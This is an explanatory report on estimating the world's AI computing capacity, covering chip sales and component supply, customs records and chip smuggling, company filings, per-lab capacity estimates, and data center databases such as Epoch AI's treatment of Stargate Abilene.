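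Epoch AI estimates supply using different evidence for each component. For advanced wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from them by an estimated price per wafer, then adjusts for other manufacturers. For CoWoS, it relies on industry reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, and for HBM, on what memory makers say about the size of the market.

| Share of global supply in 2025 | Nvidia | All four designers |
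|---|---|---|
| HBM | 69% | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 59% | about 87% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 7% | about 10% |

AI chips took most of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but little of its advanced logic, which also goes into phones and PCs. The exact shares depend on modeling choices. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that four AI chip designers used over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS capacity and about 12% of advanced logic.

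The shortage also shifted from packaging to memory during this period. The four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024, but their share dropped to about 85% after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, because newer chips have much more memory and US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI construction (CNAS (2026)). If that is right, a data center can have its building and power supply in place but still lack chips, and forecasts based only on buildings will predict new computing capacity too early.

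### How independent the component check is

The shares in the table are not independent evidence for Epoch AI's sales estimates, because the component model takes its chip volumes from the sales dataset. Epoch AI acknowledges that if it has counted too many B300s, it will also overestimate how much HBM Nvidia used. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* nevertheless lists cross-checking the sales estimates as one purpose of the component data.

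The independent information is on the supply side, and it mainly sets an upper limit. If Nvidia had used 20% more HBM than the model calculates, the four designers' share of the world's supply would rise from 90% to about 104%, which is impossible unless the supply estimate is also too low. The same increase would raise their share of CoWoS to about 99% and would barely change their share of logic. If Nvidia had used 20% less, the HBM share would fall to about 76%, which is possible because other buyers could have taken the rest. This check can therefore reveal a large overcount of recent Nvidia chips, but it is much less useful for detecting an undercount.

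Outside estimates of component use provide a somewhat different test of Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. The estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000. JP Morgan attributes those wafers to Broadcom, so its figure may include chips for Meta and others. These comparisons support Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates, although the analysts don't all publish their methods and may rely on some of the same reports.

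Epoch AI also used Nvidia's accounts to test the production costs in the model. After the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Accountants value unsold stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its estimated production cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports had given the same range.

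Those H20s never appeared in Nvidia's sales, although TSMC and the memory makers had produced parts for them. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had around 700,000 unsold H200s (about 700,000 H100e) in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China. The gap between production and sales is usually small enough to ignore, but export rules can widen it suddenly.

### Trade records and smuggling

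Sales data shows how many chips exist, and customs records can help show which countries they reached. The Federal Reserve (2026) has used monthly AI-related imports to track the growth of AI infrastructure. In October 2026, Epoch AI released estimates that combine customs data with domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

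Customs categories are broad, and most AI chips cross borders inside servers, so an analyst has to estimate how much of a shipment's value is AI hardware. The records may also be false when chips are smuggled. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some buyers evade the rules by buying through other countries.

A mismatch between two countries' trade records can reveal chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $35,000 per GPU, a typical listed price for H100 servers, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for around 90,000 H100s. Smugglers probably charge more, which would mean fewer chips. Countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods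 passing through a third port.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips through trade and government records. It describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS considers its findings an undercount because they cover only six months of government records and only shipments whose documents explicitly mention the chips.

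Epoch AI has also used public indictments and other sources to model the total amount of smuggling. Its estimate is somewhat higher than those of the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but each median lies within the others' ranges. Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow, and customs records don't show who uses rented chips.

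Smuggling barely affects the world total, because Nvidia records the sale wherever the chip ends up. It matters more for national totals, especially China's, where 90,000 smuggled H100s would equal about a sixth of the capacity of Huawei's 2025 chips.

### The world total

Epoch AI published its first world total for AI compute, more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. Running all the chips at once would take over 10 GW for the chips alone and about 20 GW with the usual overheads.

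That total missed the end of 2025 because Nvidia's figures stopped in October. Epoch AI later put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of the year. It estimated that 16 million of these were operating, assuming chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. The largest single site in its data center database, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100e, or less than 6% of cumulative sales by the end of 2025.

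The intervals for individual chips give a rough idea of the error in the total. Most extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but those for Nvidia's chips, which contribute the most to the total, are narrower. In the January dataset, the medians for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 3.5 million H100e, excluding Trainium2, which had no interval. The low ends add up to 2.8 million and the high ends to 4.3 million, which are 19% below and 22% above the sum of the medians. Applying the same percentages to 20 million gives a range of about 16 million to 24 million.

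This range assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is pessimistic, but it doesn't allow for mistakes outside the model, such as the one that nearly doubled the Trainium2 count. The total also leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes old chips that owners may have retired, but sales have grown so fast that these hardly affect the total.

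By December 2026 the true total is much higher. Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales exceeded 10 million H100e in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, buyers will have received more than 25 million H100e in 2026, and the cumulative total will pass 45 million around the end of the year.

Such extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of trend. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a single trend to all the data since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period included 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 went on sale in large numbers. At 3.3 times a year, 2026 sales would be over 33 million H100e instead of 25 million. The slower rate is the better starting point for a forecast because it describes the last two years. But it doesn't reflect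 Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had started shipping by the end of July 2026 but had no recorded sales.

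## Financial filings and company statements

Sales data gives a fairly good idea of how much AI computing capacity exists, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic has. To estimate that, trackers use company accounts, contracts, court testimony and executives' remarks. This evidence improved considerably in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that OpenAI will probably not list until 2027.

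### Owners and users

Most of the leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that belong to their parent companies, which also need them for advertising, search and other products.

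Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a rented chip under the cloud company, while its *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts it toward the developer that rents it, so the same chip can appear under two names. The owner can also be hard to identify, because outside investors sometimes hold part of a data center through a joint venture. Investors also lend the money for Anthropic's newest Google-designed chips, and Epoch AI says Broadcom and Google back the deals to make repayment more reliable.

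A data center's user can change quickly, as happened at Colossus 1. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole data center, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 accounted for about a fifth of the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the two sites. That left SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with around 1.1 million, before subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. A satellite image could not have revealed the change, since the buildings and chips stayed the same.

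SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the terms on which Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company can cancel. The notice period is only 90 days, though PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX has since rented more capacity to Google, which agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs starting in October. If those GPUs are Blackwells, they would be equivalent to another 280,000 H100s.

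Cape Fear Advisors also points out that Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to see in the sellers' accounts. These deals are a small enough part of each seller's business to be included in a total, such as Google's cloud backlog, without being listed separately. A tracker who counted only the named contracts would overestimate SpaceX's importance to Anthropic.

Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers, and the labs account for this differently. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts this computing as part of Anthropic's capacity. It made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them might raise that total by up to 25%.

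### Ranking the evidence

Disclosures differ in who has checked them and in what a company risks by getting them wrong. This is a rough ranking, from most to least reliable:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | Anthropic's compute expense for 2023 to 2025 | Gives dollars, not chips |
| Other statements in stock-market filings | SpaceX's "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" at Colossus 1 and 2 | Loosely defined terms |
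| Sworn testimony and remarks to investors | Google's statement that about half its AI capacity serves its cloud business | Rounded, and sometimes a forecast |
| Voluntary disclosures | OpenAI's 1.9 GW | The company chooses what to count |
| Press reports of private accounts | OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending | Outsiders can't check the original |
| A rival's estimate | OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic | Limited knowledge and a motive to mislead |
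| Targets and "up to" deals | OpenAI's 8 GW in Ohio | Most of it may never exist |

A single prospectus can contain both audited and unaudited figures. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that auditors had checked Anthropic's figures for 2023 to 2025 but not those for the first half of 2026. The unaudited figures still deserve more trust than those in a press release, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

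Audited accounts are more reliable than company statements, but not always more useful. To estimate how much compute a company used from its audited compute bill, trackers have to divide the bill by a rental price, which the accounts don't give. OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure is unaudited, but it is closer to what trackers want to measure.

Analysts can also use filings to estimate an upper limit on a figure the filings don't disclose. Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 shows about $2 billion in revenue, with 45% and 20% from its two largest customers and no more than 10% from any other customer. Epoch AI identifies the top two as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore spent at most $200 million that quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, so no more than about a third of the contracted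 capacity was in use.

Promotional claims are much less informative. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", a phrase that a tracker can't convert into a number of chips.

### Contracts and targets

A signed contract is better evidence of future capacity than an announcement, but a contract's total value can be misleading. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, including some "up to" maximums. Anthropic can't freely cancel $441.7 billion of its total. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how firm they are.

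The firmest part of Anthropic's total is the minimum it owes to three cloud companies whether or not it uses their chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives these minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. But Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so even these contracts don't guarantee that a supplier will finish a data center on time.

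Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is based on the October prospectus, while *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports about $895.4 billion from the version Anthropic filed a week later. Global Data Center Hub explains that the first filing reported several overlapping measures, such as purchase commitments and leases that had not started.

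The payment schedule is more useful to a forecaster than the total. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the year from October 2026. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or on contracts that someone can still terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls within the first year, so the near-term commitments are much firmer than the later ones.

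Company targets change more easily. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and that its July presentation gave $856 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes a deal for "up to" roughly 8 GW in Pike County, Ohio, of which OpenAI expects the first 800 MW by 2028. Recording the full 8 GW for 2028 would overstate the expected capacity about tenfold.

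### OpenAI's capacity from its power

OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chart marks the last figure as an estimate. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW into computing capacity with a Monte Carlo model:

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
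| Factor for IT or facility power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Factor for errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Computing capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e |

The last step requires an assumption about which chips OpenAI uses. If they were all H100s, 1,950 MW would support about 1.34 million H100e, and if they were all GB200s, about 2.36 million. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier, to allow for deployment time. Because Blackwell sales were growing fast in 2025, a longer deployment time would mean that fewer of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells and that its computing capacity was lower.

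### OpenAI's capacity from its spending

The other route starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The conversion is:

H100e = annual rate of spending / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The estimate has to use the spending rate at the end of the year, because OpenAI was renting far more chips in December than in January. If spending grew smoothly, it would have reached about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. Using the year's $16.3 billion total instead would make the estimate a third too low.

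Epoch AI's model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At $24.4 billion a year, the median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. A price of $1.50 would imply 1.86 million H100e, and $2.00 would imply 1.39 million. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025 imply prices of roughly $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts, but OpenAI probably signed some of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher.

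### How independent the two routes are

The two medians are only 6% apart, but some of that agreement is probably luck. For the end of 2024, the same methods give 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending, a gap of about 32%.

An error about the mix of chips affects the power route more than the spending route, because the survey prices per H100e-hour were almost the same for H100s and GB200s. The spending route gives another reason to think OpenAI meant IT power, because reading its figure as facility power implies a capacity below that route's entire interval.

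But both estimates start from OpenAI's own numbers. If OpenAI counted or paid for chips that suppliers had delivered but not yet made usable, both estimates would be too high. Both probably leave out the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI produced both estimates, so the result of one could have influenced the assumptions its analysts chose for the other.

Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million would be up to 13% of the total. That share is consistent with "meaningful", but a fairly wide range of other estimates would be too.

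### Anthropic's capacity

Anthropic had not published its power capacity for 2025, so Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, and it may not have known the true figure. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Anthropic's chips also come from three companies. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2, which provides about 754 H100e per MW, made up 52% of Anthropic's power capacity. The rest was Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, at about 977 H100e per MW. The average is about 865:

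1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Changing Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so the estimate depends much more on the power figure than on the mix of chips.

Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, is a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2s, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi had another 200,000 H100e, though it is less certain that Anthropic was the only user. These figures suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two sites, plus a significant number of Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. A total near 1 million H100e is therefore plausible and a total of 500,000 is very unlikely, but this evidence does little to narrow the upper limit.

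Anthropic's reported spending fits the total of 1.19 million H100e less well. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had 74% as much power according to the memo. If its spending grew smoothly, it was paying about $10.8 billion a year by the end of December. That works out to $1.03 an hour per H100e, about 40% less than the price implied for OpenAI. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic could have afforded only about 720,000 H100e, hardly more than the number at the two Amazon sites. It probably paid less because Trainium and TPUs are cheaper to rent, and its spending may have risen sharply late in the year. Still, a total somewhat below 1.19 million would fit the spending better.

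Anthropic's prospectus supports the leaked spending figure. The company's audited compute and infrastructure expense for 2025 was 160% of revenue. Revenue was reportedly $4.5 billion, which implies an expense of about $7.2 billion.

Anthropic has grown quickly since then, and its compute expense reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research accounted for most of the compute expense in the first half of the year. The third-quarter figure includes $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The similar amounts support this, although neither company's filing makes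 the connection.

Short-term prices make it harder to estimate how many chips the new spending covers. Google's deal with SpaceX works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, again assuming the chips are Blackwells. If Anthropic paid that for its short-term compute and $1.03 to $1.70 for the rest, it had an average of 1.8 million to 2.6 million H100e during the quarter. Applying the lower prices to the whole bill would give 2.6 million to 4.3 million. Both ranges are rough because Anthropic hasn't disclosed its prices, but the first is more realistic.

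### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For the labs inside larger companies, the main uncertainty is how the parent divides its chips.

| Lab | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
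| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 GPUs, of which 3.4 million were operating. Google's finance chief said around half of its AI capacity served the cloud business, but this half includes DeepMind's Gemini models when Google sells them to companies. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. These shares involve a lot of guesswork, and Epoch AI's model uses a range of 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's capacity to DeepMind's training alone. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave very little for Google's other internal uses once consumer products are included.

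Meta had about 1.7 million H100e operating and used many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025, it said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it then recruited heavily for its AI lab. Epoch AI assumes the lab got about half of Meta's operating chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, and adds a small amount for rented capacity.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for both Colossus sites and, before the deal with Anthropic, probably used nearly all the chips itself. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second cluster was running by December 31. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave 615,000 H100e, and a later run of the model raised the median to 635,000.

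The intervals are too wide to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more capacity, but OpenAI very probably had more than Anthropic, since it had also raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### The leading labs' share of world capacity

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concluded in May, before the detailed models existed, that the five labs' combined share was probably less than half. OpenAI alone had about 10% to 15%.

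The conclusion depends on how long chips take to install. If they took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were operating. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would then have had about 30% of the world total instead of a little over 20%, and the labs at Google and Meta perhaps another 15%. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add up to 5 percentage points and bring the total to about half. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that these labs had less than half of the world total.

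Epoch AI lists smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics as likely users of the rest, but doesn't estimate how much each one has.

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, are probably gaining share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's 2026 compute bill would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing even faster. If the two labs' combined capacity grew three- to fourfold in 2026, they would have 9 million to 12 million H100e at the end of the year. If chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, about 37 million H100e would be operating worldwide, so the two labs' share would rise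 from 18% to between 24% and 32%. The lower end is more likely because rental prices have risen, so the same money now pays for fewer chips.

Labs can't keep growing faster than the world's total capacity for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

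## Databases that combine the evidence

Company accounts can show roughly how much computing capacity a developer has, but they rarely show where it is or when it started running. Databases of individual sites provide some of this information by combining images, permits, power records, chip estimates and company statements. Their totals depend heavily on which sites they include.

### The GPU cluster dataset

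No comprehensive public dataset of AI clusters existed until 2025. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers relies on owners submitting their own machines, and commercial databases were closed to the public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, mainly to measure how fast the largest ones were growing. The dataset relied mostly on published statements, in keeping with Pilz and Heim's doubts about satellite images.

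The team ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", then used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to extract the names of systems from the articles. They added entries from existing lists and searched by hand for details of each system's chips, owner, location and start date. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suitable for AI, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. This threshold rose quickly. The leader in March 2025 was over 50 times as powerful as the leader in 2019, so a system that began operating that month needed more than half the 2019 leader's performance to qualify.

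Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset lists an upgraded cluster as a new entry if the upgrade raises its performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025). Adding up all the rows therefore counts some chips twice.

The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and coverage was very uneven. It included about 43% of the capacity at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 10% at Amazon's cloud business and none at Apple. It had 20% to 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google rarely publicizes. If Meta and Amazon had each owned the equivalent of a million H100s, Meta would have appeared in the dataset to have more than four times as much capacity as Amazon.

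Pilz and colleagues still considered the overall distribution broadly representative. That is hard to accept for the distribution across companies, but the country shares look more representative. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%, compared with 72% and about 10% in the later estimates from customs data and domestic production. The dataset also had better coverage of the systems that matter most to forecasters, including about half of those used in the 25 largest training runs.

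Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and directs users to its data center database. The older dataset is still useful for the years before 2024, which the newer one mostly leaves out.

### Epoch AI's data center database

Epoch AI's newer database uses satellite images and permits to check what companies and news outlets report. Its analysts generally prioritize the sites with the most computing capacity, but they include smaller ones outside the United States to make the coverage more global. They include a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of being completed. This rule excludes most of the speculative projects that inflate grid forecasts, but it also limits most of the database's coverage of the future to the next two or three years.

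Each site has a main record and a dated timeline, and many also have a list of chips. Epoch AI marks each chip type and quantity as either a company disclosure or an estimate, and labels each owner and user "confident", "likely" or "speculative". When the database had 96 sites, it listed a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, including speculative entries. It is therefore more useful for finding how much capacity a site had on a given date than for finding which developer was using it. Each record also links to a spreadsheet of the underlying calculations, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it.

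### How much of the world it covers

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that these covered roughly 15% of all AI computing capacity delivered to customers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites and 44% coverage in September 2026. By the end of November the database had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and on December 3 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

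The calculation compares the sites with the chip sales estimates:

Coverage = computing capacity at the listed sites / computing capacity deployed worldwide

A rough version of the coverage estimate is easy to reproduce. The large sites in the database range from about 790 H100e per MW of IT power at New Carlisle to 1,240 at Abilene. At an average of 1,000 H100e per MW, 15.7 GW would support 15.7 million H100e, or 42% of the 37 million projected to be operating worldwide at the end of 2026.

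The interval is so wide because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. In the numerator, errors in the power of individual sites partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about which chips companies were installing would affect many sites at once. The denominator, the world total, depends on estimated sales and on how long chips take to install. Assuming installation takes six months instead of three lowers the total for the end of 2025 by about 25%, and the same percentage reduction in the current total would raise coverage from 46% to 61%.

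The interval also extends further upward than downward because the world total, which is uncertain, is the denominator. Coverage would be 66% if the true total were 30% lower than the estimate, and 35% if it were 30% higher.

The rise from 15% to 46% slightly overstates the database's progress, because the first figure was a share of chips delivered and the second is a share of chips deployed, which is a smaller total. The 13 original sites would have covered about 20% of chips deployed. Progress has also slowed. The 13 sites added between mid-September and the end of November raised coverage by only about 2 percentage points, because the world's capacity was growing too.

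### Reconciling the evidence at Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI often has several estimates for the same site and must choose between them. For Stargate Abilene, it had six estimates of the facility power of each of the eight buildings, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. It chose 147 MW, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

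This was not an average, since the midpoint of the range is about 165 MW. Epoch AI generally trusts a power estimate based on known chips more than one based on cooling, and at Abilene it had a chip count. The developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. The standard formulas then give:

50,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 ≈ 104.5 MW of IT power

104.5 MW × 1.4 ≈ 146 MW of facility power

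The chosen figure of 147 MW per building also fits Crusoe's plan for a campus of about 1.2 GW, since eight buildings would total 1.18 GW. At 190 MW each, they would total 1.52 GW.

Crusoe had also reported 103 MW of IT power per building. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. The match is good evidence for the buildings' design capacity. But Oracle and Crusoe are partners on the project and may be quoting the same engineering figure, so their reports don't count as two independent measurements.

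The analysts also have to reconcile dates. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the two-building first phase was "live". A satellite image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as fully operational and dated Building 2 to December 24, based on a state filing consistent with later images.

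Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI observed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 started operating, so it entered both buildings as operational on November 1. The database lists 824 MW as current at Abilene, of which 618 MW comes from Oracle's statement and 206 MW from this comparison.

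The database can also be late. Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene's capacity from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on October 28, nearly seven weeks after Oracle's statement, according to its public revision log, *AI data centers updates*. Data downloaded in early October would have understated the capacity by one third.

### Commercial models and general maps

SemiAnalysis sells a much larger database, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, to cloud companies, chip and equipment suppliers, and investors. It covers more than 5,000 facilities, using property records, permits, public records requests and satellite images that software helps to measure. It also compares the chips each company is expected to receive with the power its buildings will have, to find which companies will run short. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it splits each building's power between training and inference.

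General maps of data centers are at the other end of the range. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built the *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. The atlas gives data centers' locations, operators and floor areas, but not their power or chips. PNNL's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) explains that the atlas also shows fiber, electricity and water infrastructure and suggests where companies are likely to build next, so that utilities and water suppliers can plan for the demand.

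| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | PNNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Free, with calculations | Paid, as an Excel workbook | Free |
| Scope | 99 large AI sites | Over 5,000 facilities, AI and other | US data centers of all kinds |
| Main evidence | Images, permits, company statements | Similar, plus property records and records requests | OpenStreetMap |
| Power | IT and facility | IT | None |
| Chips | By site | By operator | None |
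| Forecasts | Sites under construction | To 2032 | Likely locations |

SemiAnalysis probably gives a better picture of the whole industry because it includes so many smaller sites. But outsiders can't inspect its estimates without paying, and even the listed evidence doesn't show how it splits a building between training and inference. Commercial directories have a similar limitation. Baxtel's *Huawei*, for example, lists the company's Horinger campus in China as fully operational, but readers must request the dataset to see the power capacity.

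The atlas is free, but adding up its floor areas would count some space twice, because it sometimes lists both a campus and the buildings inside it. A data center on a county line also appears once for each county.

### Why rankings of the first gigawatt sites differ

In a September 2025 headline, Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center. Two months later, Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to pass 1 GW in January 2026 and Colossus 2 to follow in February. A one-month gap is small for a construction forecast, so either order was plausible.

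The two groups differed much more in their lists of the largest sites at the start of 2026. *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares Epoch AI's data with a SemiAnalysis video that ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, as the top two and New Carlisle as fourth. In Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle was the first site to reach a gigawatt.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis grouped campuses that could train a model together over fast network links, and it included ordinary cloud computing. It estimated that Google's Columbus cluster had over 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes Google's sites there as four campuses in three counties. Epoch AI generally groups only buildings less than 10 kilometers apart and counts only AI computing.

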